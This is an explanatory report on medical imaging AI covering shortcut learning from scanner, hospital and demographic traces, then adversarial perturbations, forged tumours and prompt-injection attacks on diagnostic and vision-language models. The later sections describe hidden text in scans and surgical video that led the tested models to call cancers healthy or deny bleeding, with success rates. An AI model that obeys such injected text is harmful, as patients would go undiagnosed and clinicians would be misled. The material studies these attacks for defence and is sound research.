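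The most direct evidence would come from tissue. If pathologists found early tumour changes in apparently normal organs that a model had flagged, but not in similar organs it had cleared, the pattern would have a biological cause that doctors could study. AI-PACED will store biological samples alongside its repeated CT scans, which may make some comparison of this kind possible.

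## How medical images reveal the patient's race, the hospital and the scanner

A chest X-ray depends on the patient's body and on how the hospital took it. The radiographer positions the patient and sets the exposure, the detector adds its own noise pattern, and the manufacturer's software sharpens edges and adjusts contrast before the image reaches the hospital's image archive (PACS). In pathology, where specialists examine thin slices of tissue, the laboratory's dyes and the slide scanner both alter the colours. Each step leaves a statistical trace, often an unrecognised pattern spread over many pixels.

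Traces of the hospital or scanner in an image can help predict a patient's demographics and illness, because hospitals see different kinds of patients. For example, one hospital may serve an older population, while another receives referrals for rare tumours.

### How a trace becomes a shortcut

Suppose a developer collects 100 chest X-rays from each of two hospitals. At hospital A, 40 of the patients have pneumonia, and at hospital B only 5 do. A classifier that recognises only the hospital can give every image from A a high score and every image from B a low one. Hospital A supplied 89% of the images with pneumonia but only 39% of those without it, so this classifier has an AUC of 0.75 on the combined images. Within either hospital its AUC is 0.5, because every patient there gets the same score. If the two pneumonia rates were equal, a classifier could still recognise the hospital from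 the images, but using that information would not lower the loss.

*AI pitfalls and what not to do* (2023) cites work by Zech and colleagues, whose models predicted pneumonia by learning which hospital an X-ray came from.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups trained models to detect infection using X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of everyone else from another, so any difference between the sources predicted infection perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model from 408 positive images, gathered from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 negative images from a single US hospital. The model lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. One of its shortcuts was the style of the small letters that mark the left or right side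 of the body. When the researchers swapped these letters between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell for the positive image and rose for the negative one.

Anyone can see those letters, although a radiologist would not consider them evidence of infection. More worryingly, some potential shortcuts, such as the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, were recognisable in both collections. A model that relied on one of these could do well at a new hospital for the wrong reason.

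### Race in chest X-rays

Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from a medical image. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treat as a social rather than biological category. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The networks also performed well on images from other hospitals. One trained on chest X-rays from Boston had an AUC of 0.97 on a collection from Stanford.

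Gichoya and colleagues then looked for a characteristic of the patients that could explain this. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of at most 0.55. Diagnoses gave at most 0.61, as did breast density combined with age. Age, sex, diagnosis and body build together reached only 0.65. Bone density differs on average between racial groups, so the researchers also clipped the brightest parts of the images, where bone appears, but the networks still had an AUC of about 0.95. Of these checks, only training on data with an equal distribution of disease lowered the image networks' performance much, to an AUC of 0.75. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, which may account for part of the fall.

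Next they tried to find where in the image the information was. They trained networks on chest X-rays that had passed through either a high-pass filter, as in Raat and Evans's mammogram experiment, or a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail and blurs the picture. Each cut-off was the diameter of a circle around the lowest frequencies, which correspond to the broadest patterns of brightness. With low-pass filtering, performance held up until the diameter fell to about 10, when the pictures were badly blurred. With high-pass filtering, it stayed high up to a diameter of 100, by which point the anatomy had disappeared and the radiologists on the team could not tell that they were looking at an X-ray.

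The information was also spread across the body. In most cases a network could predict race almost as well from one ninth of the image as from the whole, and it could do better than chance even when the image was shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels. Masking a region or filtering out a band of frequencies would therefore leave plenty of information about race in the image.

These results don't show whether the information about race comes from the patients' bodies or from the way staff took the images. Gichoya and colleagues doubted the second explanation because networks trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital still predicted race. Also, in two of the collections, every patient went through the same imaging process, "presumably independently of race".

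Lotter's 2024 paper, *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, challenges that presumption. According to Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, technical settings such as the view position were major contributors to a network's ability to detect race. The view position is the direction in which the beam crosses the body, for instance from the side, or from front to back when a patient cannot leave the bed. If patients of one race more often arrive as emergencies and have their X-rays in bed, the view helps predict race. Restricting the data to one machine does not remove this clue to race, since staff can take different views with the same machine.

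Gichoya and colleagues showed that the images contain abundant information about race and that the obvious differences between patients do not account for it. Lotter's finding traces some of this information to decisions that hospitals make and could record. It is still unclear how much would remain if all such decisions were held constant. Sutariya and Petersen also describe work by Burns and colleagues (2023), who predicted race from only the number of pixels at each brightness, without their locations. Exposure settings and body composition both affect these numbers, so the result fits either explanation.

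### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

Hill and colleagues (2024) wanted to find out how well a network can do when there is nothing medical to learn, so they trained ResNet18, a small standard network, to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives the AUC as 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for refried beans.

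A companion paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), suggests how this is possible. It used the same network design on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large US research collection that also supplied the images for the beer and bean experiment. The network identified with over 95% accuracy which clinical centre had taken an X-ray, and the centres differed in their patients' demographics and outcomes. If diets also differ between centres, a network can predict diet better than chance by recognising the centre. Some of the signal may come from the patients' bodies instead, since men tend to have larger knee bones than women and to drink more beer.

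The team then tried to remove the suspected confounders, including the clinical site and the manufacturer of the X-ray machine, but the networks still made their predictions using other patterns. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes these attempts as only marginally successful and quotes Hill as saying that a network prevented from learning one cue will learn another it had previously ignored. The networks could even predict the year an X-ray was taken.

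An auditor who has corrected for every listed confounder therefore cannot assume that no shortcuts remain. Hill and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake of assuming that a network trained for another task uses every such variable it could learn.

### Traces of scanners and dyes

The machine that takes an image can change how often a medical AI system flags it as suspicious. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (2025) tested three AI systems on mammograms from GE and Philips equipment. Each system flags a mammogram when its score exceeds a threshold. Thresholds set on GE images and applied to Philips images increased false positives by 442%, 436% and 63% for the three systems. Thresholds set on Philips images and applied to GE images lowered cancer detection by 13% to 33%. Women at the different sites were similar in age, breast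 density and the proportion who had cancer, so the equipment is the more likely cause.

Pathology images vary with how the laboratory stains the tissue and which scanner digitises the slide. Laboratories use the dyes haematoxylin and eosin, but their staining procedures differ between hospitals. Many recent classifiers build on a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images and reused for particular tasks. The foundation model converts an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that a much smaller classifier can use. Tile-level models produce an embedding for each small square of a slide, and slide-level models produce one for the whole slide.

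Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, tested six foundation models and an ordinary network, ResNet50, on 14 types of soft-tissue tumour and similar-looking conditions. They trained classifiers on slides that one British hospital had stained and scanned. They then tested them on 280 more slides from the same source and on 813 slides from many hospitals, all digitised with the same make of scanner. Average accuracy across the 14 diagnoses was as follows:

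| Model | Type | Same hospital | Many hospitals | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow | Tile-level | 92.1% | 85.9% | 6.2 |
| TITAN | Slide-level | 93.2% | 86.9% | 6.3 |
| PRISM | Slide-level | 88.2% | 81.1% | 7.1 |
| UNI-v2 | Tile-level | 93.9% | 84.2% | 9.7 |
| CONCH-v1.5 | Tile-level | 91.1% | 73.7% | 17.4 |
| Path Foundation | Tile-level | 91.1% | 73.6% | 17.5 |
| ResNet50 | Ordinary network | 82.1% | 46.6% | 35.5 |

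Chai and colleagues put the loss at 6–10%, but that range applies only to the best models. All the slides were scanned on the same make of scanner, so differences in staining are a likely cause, although the slides from other hospitals may also have come from harder cases. Adding 121 slides stained elsewhere to the training data significantly improved four of the seven models, which supports the staining explanation.

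To separate the effects of staining and scanning, the researchers cut neighbouring slices from one block of tissue per diagnosis and sent them to 30 hospital laboratories for staining. They then scanned the slides on three makes of scanner and plotted the embeddings from two of the models in two dimensions. UNI-v2's embeddings clustered by tumour type and, within each cluster, separated by scanner. TITAN's barely separated by scanner. Neither model's embeddings grouped by staining laboratory.

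From this, Chai and colleagues conclude that slide-level models are less sensitive to scanner differences. The evidence is weak because the map compares only one model of each type, and it uses three random tiles per slide for UNI-v2 but the whole slide for TITAN. A flat map can also omit information that a classifier could extract from the full embedding.

Their accuracy tests don't support a simple division between the two types either, and they suggest that the embedding maps would have been a poor guide to which classifiers would fail. When classifiers were trained on slides from one make of scanner and tested on slides from another, UNI-v2 and TITAN both stayed accurate, even though UNI-v2's embeddings had separated by scanner. PRISM, a slide-level model, became noticeably less accurate. For staining, the maps showed no grouping by laboratory, yet both mapped models lost accuracy on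 slides from other hospitals.

Images from different laboratories can differ in magnification as well as colour. In *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, Hua and Zhou (2026) recoloured images of mouth tissue to imitate five laboratories, and tested classifiers on whichever imitation they had left out of training. A classifier based on a pathology foundation model reached an AUC of 0.923. But on images from 150 patients at other institutions, every method they tried performed at chance level. Hua and Zhou attribute this to magnification, because the new images showed a different width of tissue. Good results on simulated colour changes are therefore weak evidence that a classifier will work on another laboratory's slides.

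### Why encoding does not prove reliance

Researchers usually measure encoding with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict an attribute from the values in one inner layer of a trained, frozen network. The probe's AUC shows how easily the attribute can be read from that layer.

Suppose a pneumonia classifier computes two features, the cloudiness of the lungs and a trace of the scanner, and its last layer multiplies the first by 2 and the second by 0. A probe could identify the scanner perfectly, but changing the scanner trace would not change the pneumonia score. Real networks rarely have a weight of exactly zero, so we need to measure how much an attribute affects the output.

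Networks can also encode race when it doesn't help with the task they were trained on. Sutariya and Petersen describe work by Glocker and colleagues, who found that race could be predicted about as well from chest X-ray classifiers for single diseases as from a network trained only on everyday photographs. The network trained on photographs could not have learned to use race in diagnosis, but general image features such as brightness and texture carry some information about race.

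Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured encoding and use side by side on 230,697 chest X-rays. For each of 24 patient attributes, they subtracted from the embeddings whatever a linear formula could predict from that attribute, retrained the disease classifiers and recorded how far the AUC fell. These are three of the results, averaged over six foundation models and ten findings:

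| Attribute | AUC of the probe | Fall in AUC for diagnosis after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | below 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of these attributes to read from the embeddings, but removing it mattered most. This makes medical sense because heart failure causes several of the findings, such as fluid in the lungs. How strongly an attribute was statistically associated with a finding explained about half of the variation in how much removing it mattered. How strongly the embeddings encoded the attribute explained very little beyond that.

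These results do not rule out an effect of race on the classifiers. After the subtraction, a small neural network could still recover race with an AUC of 0.91, so a more complex classifier might use it. A classifier can also rely on race in a harmful way with little change in its AUC for detecting disease. For example, a classifier's scores might follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for healthy patients and on 2 for ill ones. If it reports disease above a score of 1, it misses 15.9% of ill patients. If it then deducts 0.3 from the score of everyone in a group that makes up a fifth of both the healthy and the ill, it misses 24.2% of the ill patients in that group, but the overall AUC changes by only about 0.0015, as much as in the race experiment. The AUC within the group does not change, because the deduction keeps its members in the same order.

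Kim and colleagues' result therefore shows that race adds little to the accuracy of these classifiers, but it does not show that they treat racial groups alike.

### When a diagnostic model does use the trace

Changing how strongly a model encodes race gives stronger evidence of whether it relies on race. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained more than a hundred versions of a classifier that detects an enlarged heart, pushing some to encode race more strongly and others less. The versions that encoded race more strongly tended to have larger differences in error rates between Black and White patients (rank correlation 0.469). Some versions were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so the shortcut had not made the original more accurate.

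The same team showed that training data can strongly affect how much a classifier's performance varies with patients' age. They trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs on two sets of X-rays. In one set, patients with and without the condition had similar ages, and in the other their average ages differed by about 11 years. The team then compared classifiers that encoded age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years in predicting it. Although a probe would have given the same result for all of these classifiers, performance varied by 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced set and by 47% after training on the other.

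But unequal performance does not always come from a shortcut. Brown and colleagues also studied a skin classifier that encoded age strongly and was much worse at recognising acne in older patients. Varying how strongly it encoded age had no systematic effect on this gap, so something else caused it.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, looked for the same link across a much larger set of models. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and compared how strongly the models encoded patients' characteristics with how often they wrongly declared ill patients healthy. Stronger encoding went with a larger gap between groups in that error rate, with a correlation of 0.82 for age and 0.81 for sex and race combined. The models had different training settings, which may have affected both encoding and fairness. Together with the experiment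 on enlarged hearts, though, these correlations make it likely that some diagnostic models use demographic traces.

If a hospital uses a model to decide whose scan a doctor reads first, an ill patient whom the model wrongly labels healthy may wait longer for treatment. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, measured this error in models trained on three large US collections. In the one collection that recorded race and insurance, the error was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and those on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. In one of the other collections, the rates were highest among men and patients over 80, although some groups were very small.

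Newer models have the same problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) found that a model trained on images and text underdiagnosed women, younger patients and Black patients, and that its gaps between groups were larger than those of board-certified radiologists. RSNA's *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023) describes another foundation model whose disease-related features differed significantly between men and women, and between Asian and Black patients.

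Researchers disagree about how much of this harm comes from racial shortcuts. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took their labels from radiology reports, so if doctors had missed disease more often in some groups, the models would have learned from those mistakes. Sutariya and Petersen note that the racial gaps tend to disappear after adjusting for age, sex and the mix of diseases. Their experiment also shows that a model can encode less information about race and still perform just as unequally across racial groups. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered a probe's AUC for race from 0.623 to 0.566 on X-rays from another hospital, but the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups stayed at about 0.08.

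## How an attacker could change a medical AI system's output without visible traces

The traces a scanner leaves in an image can mislead a classifier by accident. An attacker would cause such an error on purpose, by altering the image so that the software misreads it but a doctor sees no difference. The attacker needs access to the image before the software processes it, enough knowledge of the model to choose a change that works, and a reason to prefer this method to simpler crimes.

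### Where someone could alter an image

An attacker's earliest opportunity is before the image is captured. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical eye doctor who sticks a patterned patch on the lens of a retinal camera so that another company's software classifies every patient as ill. Where insurers pay for each procedure, more diagnoses bring in more money. The doctor needs physical access to the camera but not to a computer network. However, the patch would appear in every photograph, so the fraud would work only if nobody looked at them.

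A clinic can alter an image file after the camera or scanner produces it and before sending it on. The clinic has legitimate access to the file, so it does not have to break into anything. Hospitals also receive scans from outside imaging providers, on unprotected discs or through servers with varying protection (Clusmann, Ferber et al., 2025, *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*). Someone could alter these scans in transit.

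An attacker in the hospital's image archive (PACS) might be an employee or an outsider who has broken in, perhaps to demand a ransom or disrupt the hospital. Imaging systems exchange files using DICOM, a standard that dates from before cybersecurity was a concern. *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo et al., 2021) cites an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries, where anyone could open them without hacking tools. The figure is evidence of poor security in general, but someone who could open these images could not necessarily alter them.

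An attacker could also intercept the image on its way from the PACS to the AI software, which may run on a supplier's computers outside the hospital. The attacker could then change only the copy that the software receives. The radiologist would still see the original, so the change would not need to be imperceptible. An attacker who can edit the final report could replace the software's score, and would have less need to alter the image.

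Images may also leave the hospital because an insurer wants proof before it pays or a drug company submits them as evidence from a trial. Finlayson and colleagues give three hypothetical examples of how such images could be manipulated. A dermatologist perturbs photographs of borderline moles so that the insurer's software confirms the need for surgery. An insurer perturbs mildly positive retinal images to avoid paying for operations. A company perturbs chest scans so that software measuring tumours reports a successful trial. All three already handle the images as part of their work. The examples assume that insurers and regulators will let software make or confirm such decisions.

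### Attacks on eye, chest and skin classifiers

To test whether such attacks would work, Finlayson and colleagues built three classifiers modelled on leading systems of the time. One detected diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, one a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one melanoma in photographs of skin. Each was a ResNet-50 network pre-trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and then adjusted to its medical task.

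The attack adjusts the image's pixels in small steps to raise the loss, the error measure that training lowers by adjusting the model's weights. The total change to each pixel stays within a bound, here 0.02. In the white-box version, Finlayson and colleagues computed the perturbation on the target model itself. In the black-box version, they computed it on a second model of the same design and relied on it also working on the target.

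They also tested visible patches that an attacker could add to any image. For comparison, they made ordinary patches from real images that the model had assigned most confidently to the wrong class. The classifiers' accuracy was as follows:

| Images | Eye | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Small perturbation, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Small perturbation, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
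| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The classifiers were also more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Their average confidence was 90% to 96% on unaltered images and 100% under the white-box perturbation. A hospital that sent only low-confidence cases to a doctor would have missed every one of these errors.

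Finlayson and colleagues give two reasons why medical images may be easier targets than road scenes. Radiographers position patients and set exposures in standard ways, so a perturbation does not have to survive changes in angle and lighting, as it would in front of a moving car. Specialists also disagree about many borderline scans. If an attacker perturbs only those, a reviewer who finds the software's answer debatable has no reason to suspect tampering.

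The white-box attack succeeded almost completely, as the theory of non-robust features would predict for models that rely heavily on such features. The black-box results call for more caution because the second model shared the target's design, pre-training and source of training images. A real attacker might have none of these advantages.

### How much the attacker needs to know

Bortsova and colleagues varied these advantages separately. They tested classifiers for diabetic eye disease, 14 chest X-ray findings, and breast cancer that had spread to lymph node tissue. The attacker could not send test images to the target model and had to compute every perturbation on a surrogate, a stand-in model that the attacker trains. Each perturbation could change a pixel by at most about 2.5/255.

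They first checked that the perturbations did more than add noise. When they shuffled each perturbation's values to random positions in the image, the eye classifier's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.85, and the other two classifiers were unaffected. With the values in their proper places, the same amount of change had a large effect. These are the target's AUCs when the surrogate had the same network design:

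| Target and surrogate | Eye | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Both pre-trained, same training images | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Not pre-trained, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Neither pre-trained, same training images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Neither pre-trained, different training images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

An AUC of 0.00 means the pre-trained eye classifier gave every healthy eye a higher score than every diseased one. Shared pre-training made the attack much stronger for eye and chest images, even when the target and the surrogate had different designs. With different designs, the eye classifier's AUC still fell to 0.24. For lymph node tissue, however, pre-trained models were harder to attack.

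Bortsova and colleagues found that attack transfer rose most where pre-training had most improved accuracy, and that pre-training had not improved accuracy on lymph node images. They suggest that networks keep more of what they learned from ImageNet when it is useful for the medical task, so two separately trained networks end up with more in common. This fits the explanation of transfer proposed by Ilyas and colleagues, that models that learn the same features share the same weaknesses.

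Attacks were less effective when the surrogate and target models were trained on different images, even though the two sets were random halves of one collection. A hospital's private images would probably differ more from an attacker's, which might weaken transfer further. Halving the surrogate's training set also weakened the attack on the eye classifier, whose AUC under attack rose from 0.56 to 0.75.

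Private training data may not be enough to protect a target if the surrogate starts from the same public network. Bortsova and colleagues trained some targets on a tenth of the data and attacked them with surrogates trained on other images. The pre-trained eye classifier's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13. Without pre-training, the AUC fell only from 0.61 to 0.60, but a classifier with an AUC of 0.61 is of little use to a clinic. For a developer with few images, pre-training therefore makes the classifier more accurate but also easier to attack. Developers who build on a published foundation model may face the same problem, since an attacker can build a surrogate on the same model.

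Based on these results, Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers avoid standard components where accuracy allows and keep the design and training data of security-critical systems partly secret, while still publishing how the systems were evaluated. This secrecy conflicts with the practice of publishing a model's design so that other researchers can check it, and it doesn't protect against an insider who has the model.

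Overall, they take a more moderate view of the risk than Finlayson and colleagues do. In the black-box setting, perturbations became visible before the attacks became highly effective, which suggests that medical systems "may not be very easy to attack". Even at the bound used in the table, perturbations left a subtle but visible pattern on chest X-rays. The researchers judged visibility by eye themselves and say a blinded study with medical experts would be a better test.

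### Forging or removing a tumour

A small perturbation is less useful to an attacker if a radiologist also reads the scan, because somebody may investigate when the software reports cancer in a breast that looks normal. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues therefore tried to deceive both the software and the radiologist by changing the anatomy shown in the image (*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, 2021).

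In one study, researchers trained a cancer classifier and two image generators on 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women. One generator inserted cancerous-looking tissue into normal mammograms, and the other removed it from mammograms that showed cancer. Each generator was trained against a second network, which was trained to distinguish the forgeries from real images. The classifier had correctly labelled 44 test images with cancer and 319 without. After the images were altered, it changed its answer on 42 of the 44 and 209 of the 319, or 69.1% overall.

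Five breast imaging specialists then judged whether each of 436 images, half of them forged, was real. They caught between 29% and 71% of the forgeries. The best reader judged about 82% of all the images correctly and the worst about 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. Years of experience did not seem to matter.

Training did not reliably help the specialists spot forgeries. They studied 100 real mammograms next to their forged versions, with a third image showing the difference, and then took the test again with new images. Two caught more forgeries than before, one caught fewer, and two caught about the same number. One of the two who improved also recognised only 49% of genuine mammograms as real, down from 65%.

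These figures don't directly show how often a hospital would notice forged images. The specialists had no patient histories or earlier scans, which would have helped them. But they knew they were judging whether images were real, which a radiologist with a full worklist has no reason to ask. The mammograms were also smaller than the originals, and the forgeries were harder to spot at the larger of the two sizes tested.

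The experiment differs from adversarial perturbations, with which it is sometimes grouped, because the classifier classifies the forged image correctly. If someone has erased the tumour, "no cancer" is the right output for that image. The classifier separated forged cancers from forged normal images with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.82 for real cancers and real normal images. Making a model rely less on non-robust features would not protect it from this attack.

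Attacks from 2025 and 2026 combine the aims of both methods: they change the software's answer with alterations that look natural and don't change the correct diagnosis. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to reconstruct each X-ray with slight variations, and used the classifier's own parameters to steer these variations towards a wrong answer. The AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.56 for classifiers that detect only a partly collapsed lung, and to between 0.44 and 0.49 for classifiers that detect many diseases.

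Clinicians read 95.9% of the altered single-condition images the same way as the originals, but only 73.8% of the altered many-disease images. In roughly a quarter of the many-disease images, the alteration may therefore have changed the visible signs of disease and might have misled a doctor as well as the software. The attack was white-box, so an outsider would first have to obtain the model.

In *LatAtk*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied black-box attacks on photographs of skin and retinas. Their method perturbs only the diseased area and preserves its texture, because earlier researchers had found that background changes made perturbed medical images easy to detect. It also targets the parts of the image that most affect the surrogate model's decision, on the assumption that other models use them too. The researchers report that their attacks transfer better and are better concealed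 than those of earlier methods. Defences designed around the older attacks may therefore catch fewer of the newer ones.

### Hidden instructions to models that read text

The systems described so far choose from a fixed list of labels. A vision-language model accepts images and text and answers in words, so a doctor can ask it to describe a scan. It can also read words in the image. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, adding an instruction that the user did not write, for example by printing it on the scan in a shade close to the background.

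Such text may be imperceptible, but it is an ordinary sentence rather than a non-robust feature, and anyone could read it after raising the contrast. It works because the model follows it as if it came from the user. The attacker only needs a way to add words to the image, not the model's parameters or a surrogate model. A classifier with fixed labels cannot follow written instructions, but printed characters can still mislead it if they act as a shortcut, as the side markers did in the COVID-19 X-rays.

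Clusmann and colleagues carried out 594 such attacks on four models that were current in 2024. They used 18 images of confirmed cancers, including CT and ultrasound scans, photographs of melanoma, and tissue slides. The hidden instruction told the model to describe the organ as healthy. The models missed the following shares of the cancers:

| Model | No attack | With hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
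| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The researchers placed the instruction in the text that accompanied the image, in the image itself, or in an earlier image in the same conversation. For GPT-4o and Reka Core, low-contrast or tiny writing in the image was about as harmful as large, clear writing. Low-contrast writing affected the two Claude models much less. Compared with clear writing, it lowered the share of cancers missed from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus missed 35% with no attack, so the 14% suggests that the model did not detect the faint text and that results from 18 images vary a good deal by chance.

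Clusmann and colleagues also tried some simple defences. Adding a request to behave ethically reduced successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but did not help the other three models. Asking a second copy of the model to check the first one's answer for malicious content did not protect any of the four.

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested four models on 100 video clips of operations and endoscopies. The eight tasks included spotting a sponge left in the patient. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, with 80% of its answers right, but this fell to 50% when false text stayed on screen for the whole clip. For its predecessor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, accuracy fell from 74% to 22%. Text that appeared only briefly lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy less, to 71% when shown at the start of a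 clip and 73% at the end.

In these tests the text was plain to see. For one task, recognising bleeding, Zhang and colleagues also tried less conspicuous text, either styled to look like information from the surgical equipment or written in small red letters. The table shows how often the models recognised bleeding in ten clips where it was visible, while the text falsely denied it:

| Model | No attack | Prominent text | Equipment-style text | Small red text |
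|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 77% | 93% | 87% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 57% | 90% | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 100% | 42% | 58% | 88% |
| o4-mini-high | 80% | 50% | 50% | 73% |

Disguising the text usually weakened the attack, but equipment-style text misled o4-mini-high as often as prominent text did. With ten clips per condition, the smaller differences in the table mean little. The attack also worked in the other direction. When prominent text indicated bleeding in clips that contained none, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-VL dropped from 70% to 3%.

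In another test, the models had to judge the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict. The false text made these judgements less accurate too. A surgeon who asked for the model's reasoning might therefore get a false description of the scene that supported the wrong verdict, and be less likely to notice the error.

None of these models is still current. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted the attacks better than its predecessor and sometimes flagged apparently inconsistent text in the video, so later models may be even more resistant. A hospital would have to test the model it plans to use.

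### Why not use ransomware, or replace the image?

A hospital's security team might object that an attacker who can already alter files on its network has easier options. Ransomware locks the whole hospital's computer systems and requires no knowledge of AI. Replacing a scan with another patient's or a fabricated one would mislead the doctor as well as change the software's output.

The objection seems right for extortion, because an extortionist wants the hospital to notice the damage and a perturbation is designed to go unnoticed. Evidence about real attackers also supports it. Zhang and colleagues note that ransomware attacks on healthcare escalated between 2010 and 2024 and compromise millions of patient records a year. Bortsova and colleagues quote a market forecast that 30% of cyberattacks on AI systems through 2022 would involve adversarial examples, stolen models or poisoned training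 data, but this was not a count of actual attacks.

The published evidence for attacks on diagnostic software is experimental. Finlayson et al., Bortsova et al. and Zhou et al. attacked models they had trained themselves. The two studies of hidden text used general-purpose models, not products that a regulator had cleared for diagnosis. It is therefore unclear how easily an attacker could fool a cleared product, which may use private training data and an undisclosed design. None of these studies documents such an attack on a working hospital. *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* (Blum, 2026) quotes the radiology researcher Mickael Tordjman as saying that hackers now try to steal patients' data and may "in the future" inject false data. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful perturbation of a borderline scan would look like an ordinary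 mistake by the software.

Replacing the image has become easier since Finlayson and colleagues wrote. Tordjman and colleagues tested 17 radiologists from six countries on 264 X-rays, half of them real and half made by AI, as described in RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026). At first the radiologists thought that they were assessing image quality and making diagnoses. Seven of the 17, or 41%, reported without prompting that some images looked AI-generated. (The figure refers to radiologists who noticed that there were fakes, and not to the share of fakes they found.)

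After the researchers told them about the fakes, the radiologists correctly classified 75% of the images made with ChatGPT and their real counterparts. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%. On chest X-rays from RoentGen, a specialised generator, the average was 70%. More experienced radiologists did no better. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports a similar result from another study. Software was not a dependable substitute. GPT-4o, which had made the ChatGPT images, was only 85% accurate, according to Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*.

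An accuracy of 75% would not be enough to find rare forgeries in daily work. If one image in 1,000 were fake and radiologists were equally accurate on real and fake images, then out of 100,000 images they would catch 75 of the 100 fakes but also flag almost 25,000 genuine images. Only about one in 330 flagged images would be fake.

A forged image would thus be more effective than a perturbation for an outsider who wants to harm a patient or discredit a hospital's records, at least when a doctor reads the scan. A perturbation is more useful for sabotage when no doctor immediately checks the software's output, for example when the software decides which scans a radiologist reads first.

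Fraud gives an attacker the strongest reason to perturb a scan rather than substitute another. Finlayson and colleagues point out that retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. An insurer can compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones, or search its files for the same image under another name. A scan taken from another patient risks failing both checks. A fabricated scan would pass the search for duplicates but could still fail the comparison with earlier images. A perturbed scan would pass both because it shows the right patient. Digitally signing images at the scanner would expose later changes, but it would not expose a patch on the lens, which alters the image before it is signed.

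Dishonest clinics also have simpler ways to commit fraud. Some choose billing codes that pay more than the treatment justifies, and others perform unnecessary treatment. A Florida dermatologist received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures, which did not require deceiving any software. Estimates of healthcare fraud run to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so there are people with a financial motive and legitimate access to images. They would gain from learning to perturb images only if an insurer used software to assess those images before paying.

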